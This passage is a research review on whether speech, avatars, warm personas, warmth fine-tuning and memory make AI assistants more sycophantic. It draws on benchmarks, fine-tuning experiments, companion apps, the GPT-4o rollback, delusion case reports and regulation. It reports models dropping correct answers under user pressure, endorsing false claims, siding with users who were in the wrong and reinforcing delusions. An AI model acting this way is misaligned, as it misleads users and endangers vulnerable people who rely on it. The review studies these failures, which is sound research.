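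Researchers could save money by having each person use all four assistants, which removes differences between people from the comparison. If any two of a person's ratings were correlated at 0.5, about 392 people would be enough to detect an interaction of 0.2. But people who use an honest and a flattering assistant within the same hour are more likely to recognise the flattery than people who use only one. This design could therefore make flattery seem to backfire more often than it does in everyday use.

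Separate groups avoid that problem, and recruiting 3,136 people seems feasible for a study of an on-screen avatar, since that is about 30% more than Cheng and colleagues recruited for their text experiments. Testing a robot on that scale would be much harder because it has to meet every participant in person.

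## Tests of whether speech and warm personas make models more sycophantic

An experiment can have one model write every reply, then show some people the text and others a talking face. Developers of real avatars usually change other things along with the face. The model has no information about its face unless the instructions describe it, but users may speak instead of typing, the instructions may describe a friendly character, further training may make the model warmer, and the product may store information about its users. Any of these changes could make the answers more sycophantic, whatever people think of the face.

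### Spoken pressure from users

*Hearing is Believing?* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of speech with SYAUDIO, a benchmark of 4,319 multiple-choice questions about audio recordings. In one, the model must pick the best of a piano learner's attempts at Mozart. Others are spoken arithmetic problems or moral scenarios. After the model answers, the user expresses doubt, rejects the answer, asks "Are you sure?" or suggests another option, without giving any evidence. In another version, the user instead includes a suggested answer in the question, also without evidence.

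The benchmark has two scores:

- The misleading susceptibility score is the percentage of initially correct answers that the model changes under pressure.
- The correction receptiveness score is the percentage of initially wrong answers that the model puts right.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then abandons 20 of those answers and corrects 5 of the 20 it got wrong. Its susceptibility score (20 of 80) and its receptiveness score (5 of 20) are both 25%. A good assistant would score low on susceptibility and high on receptiveness.

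Yao and colleagues presented the arithmetic and moral questions in every combination of text and speech. The model columns and the first average column show susceptibility, and the last column shows average receptiveness.

| Question | User's pressure | Qwen2-Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Average susceptibility | Average receptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 34.76 | 3.59 | 3.79 | 14.05 | 30.56 |
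| Text | Speech | 42.42 | 5.64 | 7.24 | 18.44 | 24.37 |
| Speech | Text | 45.09 | 4.08 | 6.41 | 18.52 | 19.14 |
| Speech | Speech | 80.15 | 20.50 | 23.88 | 41.51 | 22.67 |

Using speech in one place raised average susceptibility by about 4 points, but using it in both raised it by 27. Qwen2-Audio, a small open model, raises the average, but without it, susceptibility still rose from about 4% in text to 22% in speech.

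Some of these changes are clearly deference to the user. In most of the tests where the user suggested an answer in writing after a spoken question, models that abandoned their original answer switched to the user's suggestion more than 60% of the time. If they had switched at random among the three other options, they would have picked it about 33% of the time.

However, deference may not explain the whole increase. A model that gave more weight to a spoken user should also accept more valid corrections, but receptiveness to them fell from 37% to 25% for Gemini and from 36% to 17% for GPT-4o mini when everything was spoken. Yao and colleagues suggest that models may also retain spoken evidence less reliably. If so, a model would give in to a user's objection more easily because it had a poorer grasp of the question.

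Fast speech made models slightly more susceptible and slow speech slightly less, while background noise had no consistent effect. The main tests used synthetic speech, but recordings of three people reading 100 of the arithmetic questions led to similar conclusions.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in the table, and multiple-choice questions are a narrow test of conversation. The result also matters only for assistants that process speech directly, because a model receives text if software transcribes the user's words first. In the Singapore survival experiment, students typed to the man on the screen, so spoken pressure could not have made his replies more agreeable.

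### Voice modes in newer assistants

Commercial voice modes can also answer differently from their text versions. In July 2026, Lee, Lee and colleagues gave the same story to the voice and text modes of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, 30 times each (*Not the Same Protector*, 2026). In the story, the user got into an argument over a personal item, made physical contact first, and ended up upset and injured.

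| Content of the reply | Voice (of 120) | Text (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | 110 | 107 |
| Advice to get medical care | 81 | 120 |
| Blame for the other person | 13 | 87 |

By this measure, voice modes took the user's side much less often. SYAUDIO might lead one to expect the opposite, but this study did not measure sycophancy. Blaming someone who has caused an injury may be fair, and three of the four models gave much shorter replies by voice, which left less room for blame. Length does not explain every difference, since GPT's voice and text replies were about equally long, yet only its voice replies sometimes left out medical advice. These assistants are more recent than those in SYAUDIO, though newer versions now exist.

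Leading questions are a closer test of sycophancy, because they invite the assistant to accept a false assumption. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), an audit by the news-rating company NewsGuard, tested voice assistants on 20 false claims. ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live together repeated the claims in 27 of 120 tests, and 19 of these failures came from requests for a script that presented the claim as true. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*, each assistant failed about 5% of the neutral questions, or about two failures between them. The remaining failures, about six, came from the 40 leading questions.

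Amazon's Alexa+ repeated none of the claims, so speaking aloud does not always make an assistant endorse falsehoods. Because the audit did not test text modes, it can't show whether speech made ChatGPT or Gemini worse.

### Friendly characters in the instructions

The easiest way to give an avatar a personality is to describe it in the model's instructions. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, wrote 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. They had 13 small open models play each one and respond to 4,950 messages in which a user gave an opinion and sought agreement. They measured how agreeable each persona was by having the model fill in a personality questionnaire for it.

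In nine of the models, more agreeable personas agreed with users more often, with correlations of up to 0.87. But in the same nine models, the average persona was less sycophantic than the model with no persona. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with users 36% of the time by default and an average of 5% of the time with a persona. Nearly all its personas, including friendly ones, scored below the default.

So a friendly character can be more sycophantic than a stern one yet no more sycophantic than a plain assistant. Part of the drop could come from the scoring, which looked for keywords and patterns and may have missed agreement phrased in a character's own style. The models were also much smaller than those behind most commercial assistants.

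Tests of finished companion apps cannot isolate the effect of the persona. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) found that the companion app Replika often mirrored or normalised risky statements by simulated vulnerable users, but the study had no version of Replika's model without the companion persona for comparison.

### Training for warmth

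Developers can also train a model to be warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did this with GPT-4o and four open models (Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral Small and Qwen 32B) in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies to be warmer without changing their meaning. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with the original.

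The test questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The researchers asked each question alone and with added statements, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately" or "I think the Earth is flat." The table shows how much more often the warm models were wrong.

| User's message | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
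| With admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| With sadness | 11.9 |
| With a false belief | 11.0 |
| With a false belief and emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models made more errors even when users stated no belief, so more than half of the increase with false beliefs was probably a general loss of accuracy, while the rest is consistent with sycophancy. Lonely or distressed users often reveal both their feelings and their beliefs, so an avatar for them would combine the two conditions in which the warm models did worst.

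Users who speak may reveal their sadness only in their tone of voice, which could affect a model's response less than words would. *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for speech models, found that leading models usually recognise an audible cue when asked about it, but often fail to act on it unless someone puts it into words.

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing models to be warm, without any training, also tended to reduce accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

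In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth causes these declines. They fine-tuned three open models, including Llama 8B, on 15,870 conversations of the same type, once with warm rewrites and once with the original replies. Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. They attribute the damage to the mismatch between the long, casual training conversations and the short factual tests.

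This seriously challenges the findings on accuracy, but it is a weaker challenge to those on sycophancy because the three models gave the sycophantic answer more than 93% of the time before any training, which left little room for an increase.

Another of their experiments suggests that uniform warmth does make models less honest under pressure. They used training examples closer to the tests, with either warm replies throughout or a tone suited to each task, such as firmness towards a user who is wrong. On a benchmark of honesty under pressure, all three models scored lower after uniformly warm training than they did before it or with the varied tone. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, fell from 0.50 to 0.27 with uniform warmth and to 0.42 with the varied tone. Training a model to be warm in every reply is therefore probably a risk, but the risk is smaller if the model also learns when to be firm.

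Rewarding a model for being supportive can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write scoring rules for desirable qualities, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". The researchers trained a small Llama model with rules for 20 qualities chosen as likely to encourage sycophancy, and again with rules for the opposite qualities. Rewarding the chosen qualities produced inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% for the opposites. For supportiveness, the gap was 6 percentage points.

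### Memory and user profiles

Companion avatars usually keep past conversations, a profile of the user or both. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied both using data from 38 students at US colleges, who made an average of 90 requests each to a text chatbot over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on 10 conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the person had done something wrong.

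The models answered with no background, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile that software had extracted from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
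| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

A short profile thus had more effect than the full conversations in three of the models. However, the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which Jain and colleagues think may have mattered more than the information about the user. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) also found that memory systems increased sycophancy more than plain chat history did, and traced much of the increase to the step that extracts memories.

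Models can also adapt their point of view to the user's without openly agreeing. Students rated how closely a model's explanations of political issues matched their views. The ratings rose by up to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model had correctly inferred the students' views from the conversations.

Unrelated conversations also made three of the models more sycophantic, by 5 to 15 points, so information about the user is not always the cause. In Zewe, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a long conversation about science, mathematics and programming before the question, inappropriate agreement fell by 1.5 points.

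The experiment tested 14 models with invented users. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the question, raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the match with the user mattered here. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. A product that inserts the profile before every reply could therefore be more sycophantic than one that inserts it once at the start.

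Memory may also affect a model's emotional tone and judgement differently. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that information about the user made nine models more emotionally aligned with the user, but its effect on their independence of judgement depended on their role.

All the models in the table have since been superseded, and newer ones may be more resistant. GPT-5.1, the most recent of the five, showed no significant change with either conversations or profiles. Among Bhattacharjee and colleagues' 14 models, the increase ranged from 21.4 points for the older GPT-4o Mini to 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus, which has also been superseded. These models differ in more than age, so the trend is uncertain.

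### Separating the answer from its reception

An avatar can mislead more people by giving worse answers or by making the same answers more convincing. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people tell an assistant about a false belief. The text assistant endorses the belief 20% of the time and the avatar 30%, roughly the increase that Ibrahim and colleagues found after warmth training. Of the people who receive an endorsement, 50% act on it if they read it and 55% if they hear it from the avatar.

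| Source of the answers | Presentation | People misled |
|---|---|---|
| Text assistant | Text | 1,000 × 20% × 50% = 100 |
| Text assistant | Face | 1,000 × 20% × 55% = 110 |
| Avatar product | Text | 1,000 × 30% × 50% = 150 |
| Avatar product | Face | 1,000 × 30% × 55% = 165 |

An experiment that uses a fixed script compares the first two rows and shows 10 more people misled. It correctly measures the effect of the face but leaves out most of the harm. Cohn and colleagues ran this type of experiment when they added speech to a chatbot and kept the wording the same.

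Researchers who compare the two real products find 65 more people misled, and might wrongly attribute all 65 cases to the face. The peer-support experiment had this weakness because its voice-only assistants and virtual humans came from different companies. In trust ratings, the two effects could cancel out if the face made the assistant more likable but the assistant's constant agreement made it less credible.

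Researchers can separate the effects by recording answers from both products and showing each set once as text and once through the face, as in the table. They can also test the answers without recruiting participants, by sending the same questions containing mistakes to a model with and without the avatar's speech input, persona, training and memory. About 290 questions for each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in how often the model endorses the mistake.

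## Evidence from deployed assistants and companions

Several widely used assistants gained a voice and a visible character in 2026. Their users far outnumber the participants in any experiment, but the products combine features that researchers try to separate. Someone who trusts an assistant with a face may be reacting to the face, the agreeable answers or the assistant's memory of earlier conversations. They may also have chosen the assistant because they already wanted a companion.

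### Products with a voice, face or body

Meta introduced Muse, an agent that can shop and carry out other tasks, on 8 September 2026. It later gave Muse a fuzzy mascot with rosy cheeks called Jolly (Sataua, *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse*, 2026). Speech and expressive avatars followed in November (Meta, *Give Your Muse a Voice*, 2026). The avatar reacts with matching expressions and gestures as it listens and speaks, according to a longer copy of the announcement (WebWire, *Give Your Muse a Voice*). Such an avatar could look delighted by a user's plan while its words stay neutral. In December, Meta began selling a portable device for talking to Muse (Meta, *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse*, 2026).

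OpenAI launched its Dots agents on 29 September. *Introducing dots* shows them as plush characters. Users can also call a Dot, and it learns their preferences and ways of thinking as they work together, according to the Japanese version of the announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026). In December, OpenAI extended Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). After a month, a user's trust in a Dot could come from its character, its voice or what it has learned about them.

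Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, defines companion chatbots as offering a persistent character and a continuing relationship rather than help with a task. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added two animated companions to its assistant Grok: Ani, an anime-style woman, and Rudy, a rude red panda (Engadget, *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'*, 2025). According to The Independent's *Musk’s AI launches two animated ‘companions’*, they combined animation and voice and had few safeguards against violent or sexually explicit conversations. Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, reports that adult uses account for "well over half" of Grok's traffic, but that figure covers all of Grok, not just its companions.

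*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Replika, an older companion app, had about 30 million users by 2024. Its rival Character.AI lets people create characters and talk to them.

### Mascots and trust in agents

Companies hope that these characters will make people trust their agents. In *Tech Companies Roll Out Cuddly Mascots to Ease AI Anxiety*, the journalist Dave Lee (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal article that describes the aim as making assistants "a little more approachable, distinct and trustworthy". OpenAI also gave Fortune practical reasons for using them: different names and appearances help people tell agents apart when several share a workspace, and animated cues show when an agent is working.

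Justin Joseph, who teaches public relations at Boston University, told Fortune that people may infer from a cute character that the agent behind it is safe and trustworthy. This is an expert's prediction, not a measurement. Sataua also cites a survey in which 72% of respondents said they would not share their card details, and only 31% would let an AI agent that knew their tastes shop for them. These figures do not compare agents with and without a character. A friendly character can also annoy people, as Microsoft's animated paperclip, Clippy, annoyed many users.

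Meta's Muse prepares purchases and shows the total for the user to approve. Meta could measure the effect directly by randomly hiding Muse's avatar from some users and comparing how often each group approved bad deals. To study sycophancy, it would also have to vary whether Muse praised the user's choice or pointed out its drawbacks.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The most public example of users noticing sycophancy in text is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI began to withdraw three days after its release in April 2025. Users shared screenshots of the model's extravagant praise. LaMontagne writes in *AI Sycophancy* that if someone asked about a risky business idea, the model would find a way to tell them they were right. In its statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI wrote that "ChatGPT’s default personality deeply affects the way you experience and trust it."

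The episode shows that people can notice blatant sycophancy without seeing a face or hearing a voice, but not how many did, because a small fraction of ChatGPT's users could have produced all the complaints. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the small number of users who tried the new version before its release seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

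Two features of the episode probably made the sycophancy easier to notice. Regular users could compare the new version with the one they had used a few days earlier, which people who start with a sycophantic companion cannot do. Written answers are also easy to copy and share. If an avatar had said the same things aloud, users might have been just as annoyed but had less evidence to show others. There was no avatar version to compare, so the episode cannot show whether a face would have hidden the flattery or made it more obvious.

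### Who chooses a companion

Studies of people who already use companions are prone to selection bias. One App Store reviewer who had used other "AI girlfriend" apps installed Grok just to try Ani, and praised her moving, talking 3D model. This person clearly wanted a virtual partner before trying Ani, though a single review cannot show how common that is.

Comparing apps can mislead if they attract different users. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of lonely users and 5% of other users become dependent on any chatbot, whether or not it has a face. If 60% of an avatar app's users are lonely, 14% of its users will become dependent. If 20% of a text app's users are lonely, 8% will. The avatar app would appear almost twice as risky only because more of its users are lonely.

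In the four-week trial of ChatGPT's voice modes, random assignment avoided this problem, but the trial did not test a face.

### Replika users on Reddit

Yuan and colleagues used a year of posts from before and after people joined Replika forums on Reddit. They identified 3,451 active users by phrases such as "my Replika", and compared them with two other groups: people who posted in forums about Amazon Alexa or Google Assistant, and people who posted about films or cute animals. The comparison is a difference of differences:

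(Replika users after − Replika users before) − (other users after − other users before)

This calculation removes lasting differences between the groups, such as Replika users having always written more about their feelings. It also removes changes that affected everyone on Reddit. The researchers also matched people with similar histories to make the comparison fairer.

After they joined the forums, Replika users wrote more about emotions, grief and other people. Their posts became more readable but contained more language associated with loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Interviews with 15 companion users included accounts of emotional validation and chances to practise social situations, but also of over-reliance and withdrawal from other people.

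The method cannot remove the effect of an event that happens at about the same time as someone starts using Replika. One person on the forum wrote about losing friends and asked whether Replika could help with the loneliness. If that person's posts became lonelier over the next year, the lost friendships could be the reason. Someone's first forum post may also come long after they started using the app.

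The comparison with Alexa and Google Assistant users does not isolate the effect of Replika's face either, because the products also differ in their purpose and the wording of their replies. Alexa and Google Assistant speak, but they don't usually act as a friend or partner. Searching for "my Replika" also favours people attached enough to the app to call it that.

### Attachment to a plain chatbot

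A study with a plain text chatbot gives better evidence about whether attachment requires a face. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues first surveyed 303 users of Replika or Character.AI. People who saw their companion as more capable of thinking, planning and acting tended to feel a stronger relationship with it, and to engage with it and depend on it more. When the researchers analyzed several perceptions together, perceived agency predicted the relationship more consistently than perceived human-likeness. These are correlations, so attachment may also lead people to see more agency in a companion.

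The researchers then invited some of these users to talk to a new chatbot once a week for four weeks. It ran on GPT-4.1 in an ordinary chat window and could draw on earlier sessions. It had no face and very little persona, since its instructions only called it "an AI companion" and told it to listen and respond briefly. Of the 110 people who completed the first week, 84 completed the last.

The table shows how much lower people rated the new chatbot than their own companion, in points on 7-point scales.

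| Rating | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Feeling of being with a friend | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Closeness and uniqueness of the bond | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that, from the third week, people's views of the new chatbot moved closer to their views of their own companions. By the fourth week, the gaps in human-likeness and attachment were no longer statistically significant, but people still felt a clearly weaker bond with the new chatbot.

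Much of the similarity was there from the start, probably because people carried over expectations from their existing companions. The gaps widened in the second week, then narrowed again. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to drop out of the study, that could explain some of the narrowing.

People therefore seem able to become attached to a chatbot without a face, at least if they already have a companion. A face might still help them form their first attachment, which they could then transfer to a text-only chatbot. The study did not vary how much the chatbot agreed with people or measure whether they believed it, so it provides no direct evidence about trust in sycophantic answers.

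### Reports of delusions

The most serious concern about chatbots that are both agreeable and human-like comes from reports of people who developed delusions during intensive chatbot use. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) describes three common themes: a spiritual awakening or hidden truth, a conscious or godlike AI, and an AI that returns the user's love. Most cases begin with everyday use. Then the user mentions an unusual belief, the chatbot affirms and develops it, and the user returns with a stronger version.

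The researchers propose that sycophancy and human-likeness work together. An agreeable answer supports the belief, and a humanlike manner makes the answer seem to come from someone who understands. But they stress that nobody has shown that chatbots cause psychosis. The evidence consists of media stories, individual case reports and early observational data, and dramatic cases are more likely to reach journalists. Some people may already have been becoming ill, and the chatbot may have shaped what their delusions were about without causing them.

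OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 of 800 million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would have shown the same signs without ChatGPT, so the figure does not measure how many people it made ill.

An assistant can agree with users and seem humanlike through text alone. Au Yeung and colleagues simulated conversations modelled on media reports and found that every language model they tested reinforced delusions to some degree. On average, the models offered safety advice in only about 40% of the turns that called for it. They also cite a study of 3,500 people in ten countries, in which 68% rated GPT-4o as humanlike, mainly because the conversation flowed well and the model seemed to understand the user's point of view.

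The researchers conjecture that voice and video could strengthen the effect by adding facial expressions and tone. Their review does not compare text cases with voice or avatar cases. They recommend that clinicians ask patients whether they used text, voice or a companion app, how often they used it, and whether they had named the AI. Researchers could use these records to make the comparison if they also knew how many people used each form. If, hypothetically, 10 of 100 cases involved avatars but only 2% of all chatbot users had them, the rate of such cases would be about five times as high among avatar users as among other users. Even then, the reason might be that people prone to delusions are more likely to choose avatars.

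### Rules on companions and manipulation

US officials have focused mainly on what chatbots say. In December 2025, the National Association of Attorneys General told Meta, OpenAI, Replika, xAI and other companies in a letter that "sycophantic and delusional GenAI presents a danger to the public, including children". The association called for more safeguards, but its letter is not a law.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human traits and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. A face can count as a human trait, but a text chatbot without one can also qualify. The law exempts some customer service bots, game characters and simple voice assistants. It is less clear how the law applies to an agent like a Dot, which has a character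 and learns about its user but mainly performs tasks.

The law requires companies to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law does not ban avatars or require chatbots to disagree with mistaken users. Its disclosure rule may do little about sycophancy, since Cheng and colleagues found that labelling advice as AI-written lowered trust without significantly reducing the effect of sycophantic replies.

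China has addressed emotional manipulation more directly. Its internet regulator published draft measures on humanlike AI services in December 2025, and the final version took effect in July 2026. The draft covered services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users through text, images, sound or video, so it applied to avatars as well as text chatbots. It barred companies from using "emotional traps" to push users into unreasonable decisions and from designing services to replace social contact or create dependence. It also required services to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use.

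The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation, whether through words or images, since February 2025. The ban covers techniques that are deceptive or that people cannot consciously perceive, if they distort decisions in a way likely to cause significant harm. It could apply to an avatar that secretly copied users' head movements to persuade them, but probably not to ordinary flattery unless the flattery was deliberately manipulative and likely to cause significant harm.
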